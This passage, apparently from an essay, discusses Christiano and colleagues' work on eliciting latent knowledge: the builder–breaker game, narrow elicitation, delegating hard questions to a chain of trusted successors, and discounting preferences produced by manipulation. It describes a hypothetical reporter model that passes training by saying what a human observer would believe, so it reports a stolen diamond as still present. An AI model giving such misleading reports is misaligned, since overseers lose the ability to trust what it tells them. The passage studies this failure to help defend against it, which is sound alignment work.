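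They look for a training method through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder might propose training the reporter on simple cases in which people can tell what happened. The breaker then describes a reporter that passes this training by working out what a person watching the video would believe, rather than by reporting what the prediction model knows. It gives the same answers as the intended reporter in all the simple cases, but if a theft relies on physics that people don't understand, it will say that the diamond is still there.

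To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows it is. The breaker should use a clear case of robbery, such as someone quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and taking the original, and avoid unclear ones, such as replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years. The builder can ask for more details and argue that the scenario is inconsistent. The scenario doesn't have to be likely, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case.

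Under these rules, something like the competence premise must hold before the breaker can claim a counterexample. The theft can be as strange as the breaker likes, as long as the question about the diamond remains ordinary. Critics of value specifications can also use strange cases that raise ordinary questions. The drug in the forced bliss case is imaginary, but the patients clearly refused it. The leaky computer case fails this test because it is unclear how many minds there are. The comparison has limits, since Christiano and colleagues are testing a way to train a model to answer factual questions, and it is harder to show that a verdict about value is unambiguously wrong.

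Christiano and colleagues would consider it very promising progress if the breaker could find only cases where people said "maybe that's a mistake". They don't claim that this would show that the method is correct.

### Leaving the unclear questions for later

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues explain that they concentrate on clear questions, which they call "narrow" elicitation, because they think this may be enough for safety. If AI systems can keep people safe, people can grow wiser and leave their future selves to answer the hard questions about what they want. They also argue that if it ever becomes ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI doesn't need to give correct answers in ambiguous cases. They set aside model splintering, which they describe as in some sense the "other half" of the problem.

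Some of their examples replace an unclear question with a clearer one about causes. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result is a strawberry. But we can ask whether it came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from a seed, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. If somebody replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute, we may not know whether it is still the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

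This helps with the leaky computer. We may be unable to say how many minds it has, but we can ask why it has a million strands. If the machine built them only because the formula scores each strand separately, we should stop the machine, whichever count of minds is right.

The method doesn't help when people's concept is too confused. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows about viruses, and people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should probably say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If a poisoner made them ill, it should say that miasma wasn't the cause. But Christiano and colleagues wouldn't accept a case about miasma as a compelling counterexample, because the concept isn't rich enough to give unambiguous answers. They regard what the AI ought to say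 as a problem for philosophy.

To leave hard questions to the future, people have to choose whom to trust with them. Christiano and colleagues sketch a procedure in which you use an AI's predictions to pick the person you would most like to decide for you, usually yourself a day or so from now. That person picks another, and so on, until someone late in the chain understands the far future well enough to judge it. Small risks could add up over many steps. If each daily step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lasting mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake over a thousand days would be 63%. Christiano and colleagues accept that the process may go wrong, but reply that people already take this risk, because what they do each day affects who they will be the next.

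Manipulation is a further danger. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a brilliant marketer shows you a ten-second advertisement, and five years later you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. Nothing in your reasoning looks wrong to you. They suggest comparing the many futures that seemed equally good to you beforehand. If you care about paperclips only in the future with the advertisement, the AI should discount what you say in that future. They call this their best guess and admit that it needs much more work.

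Their claim that ambiguity means something has already gone wrong is also too strong. Ventilators made it harder to say exactly when some patients had died, but they were a medical advance. People's concepts may also leave open whether language models have minds, and how many, and this question arises from the ordinary use of a product. People may later understand such questions better, but developers who run a model in millions of conversations at once are already acting on some answer.
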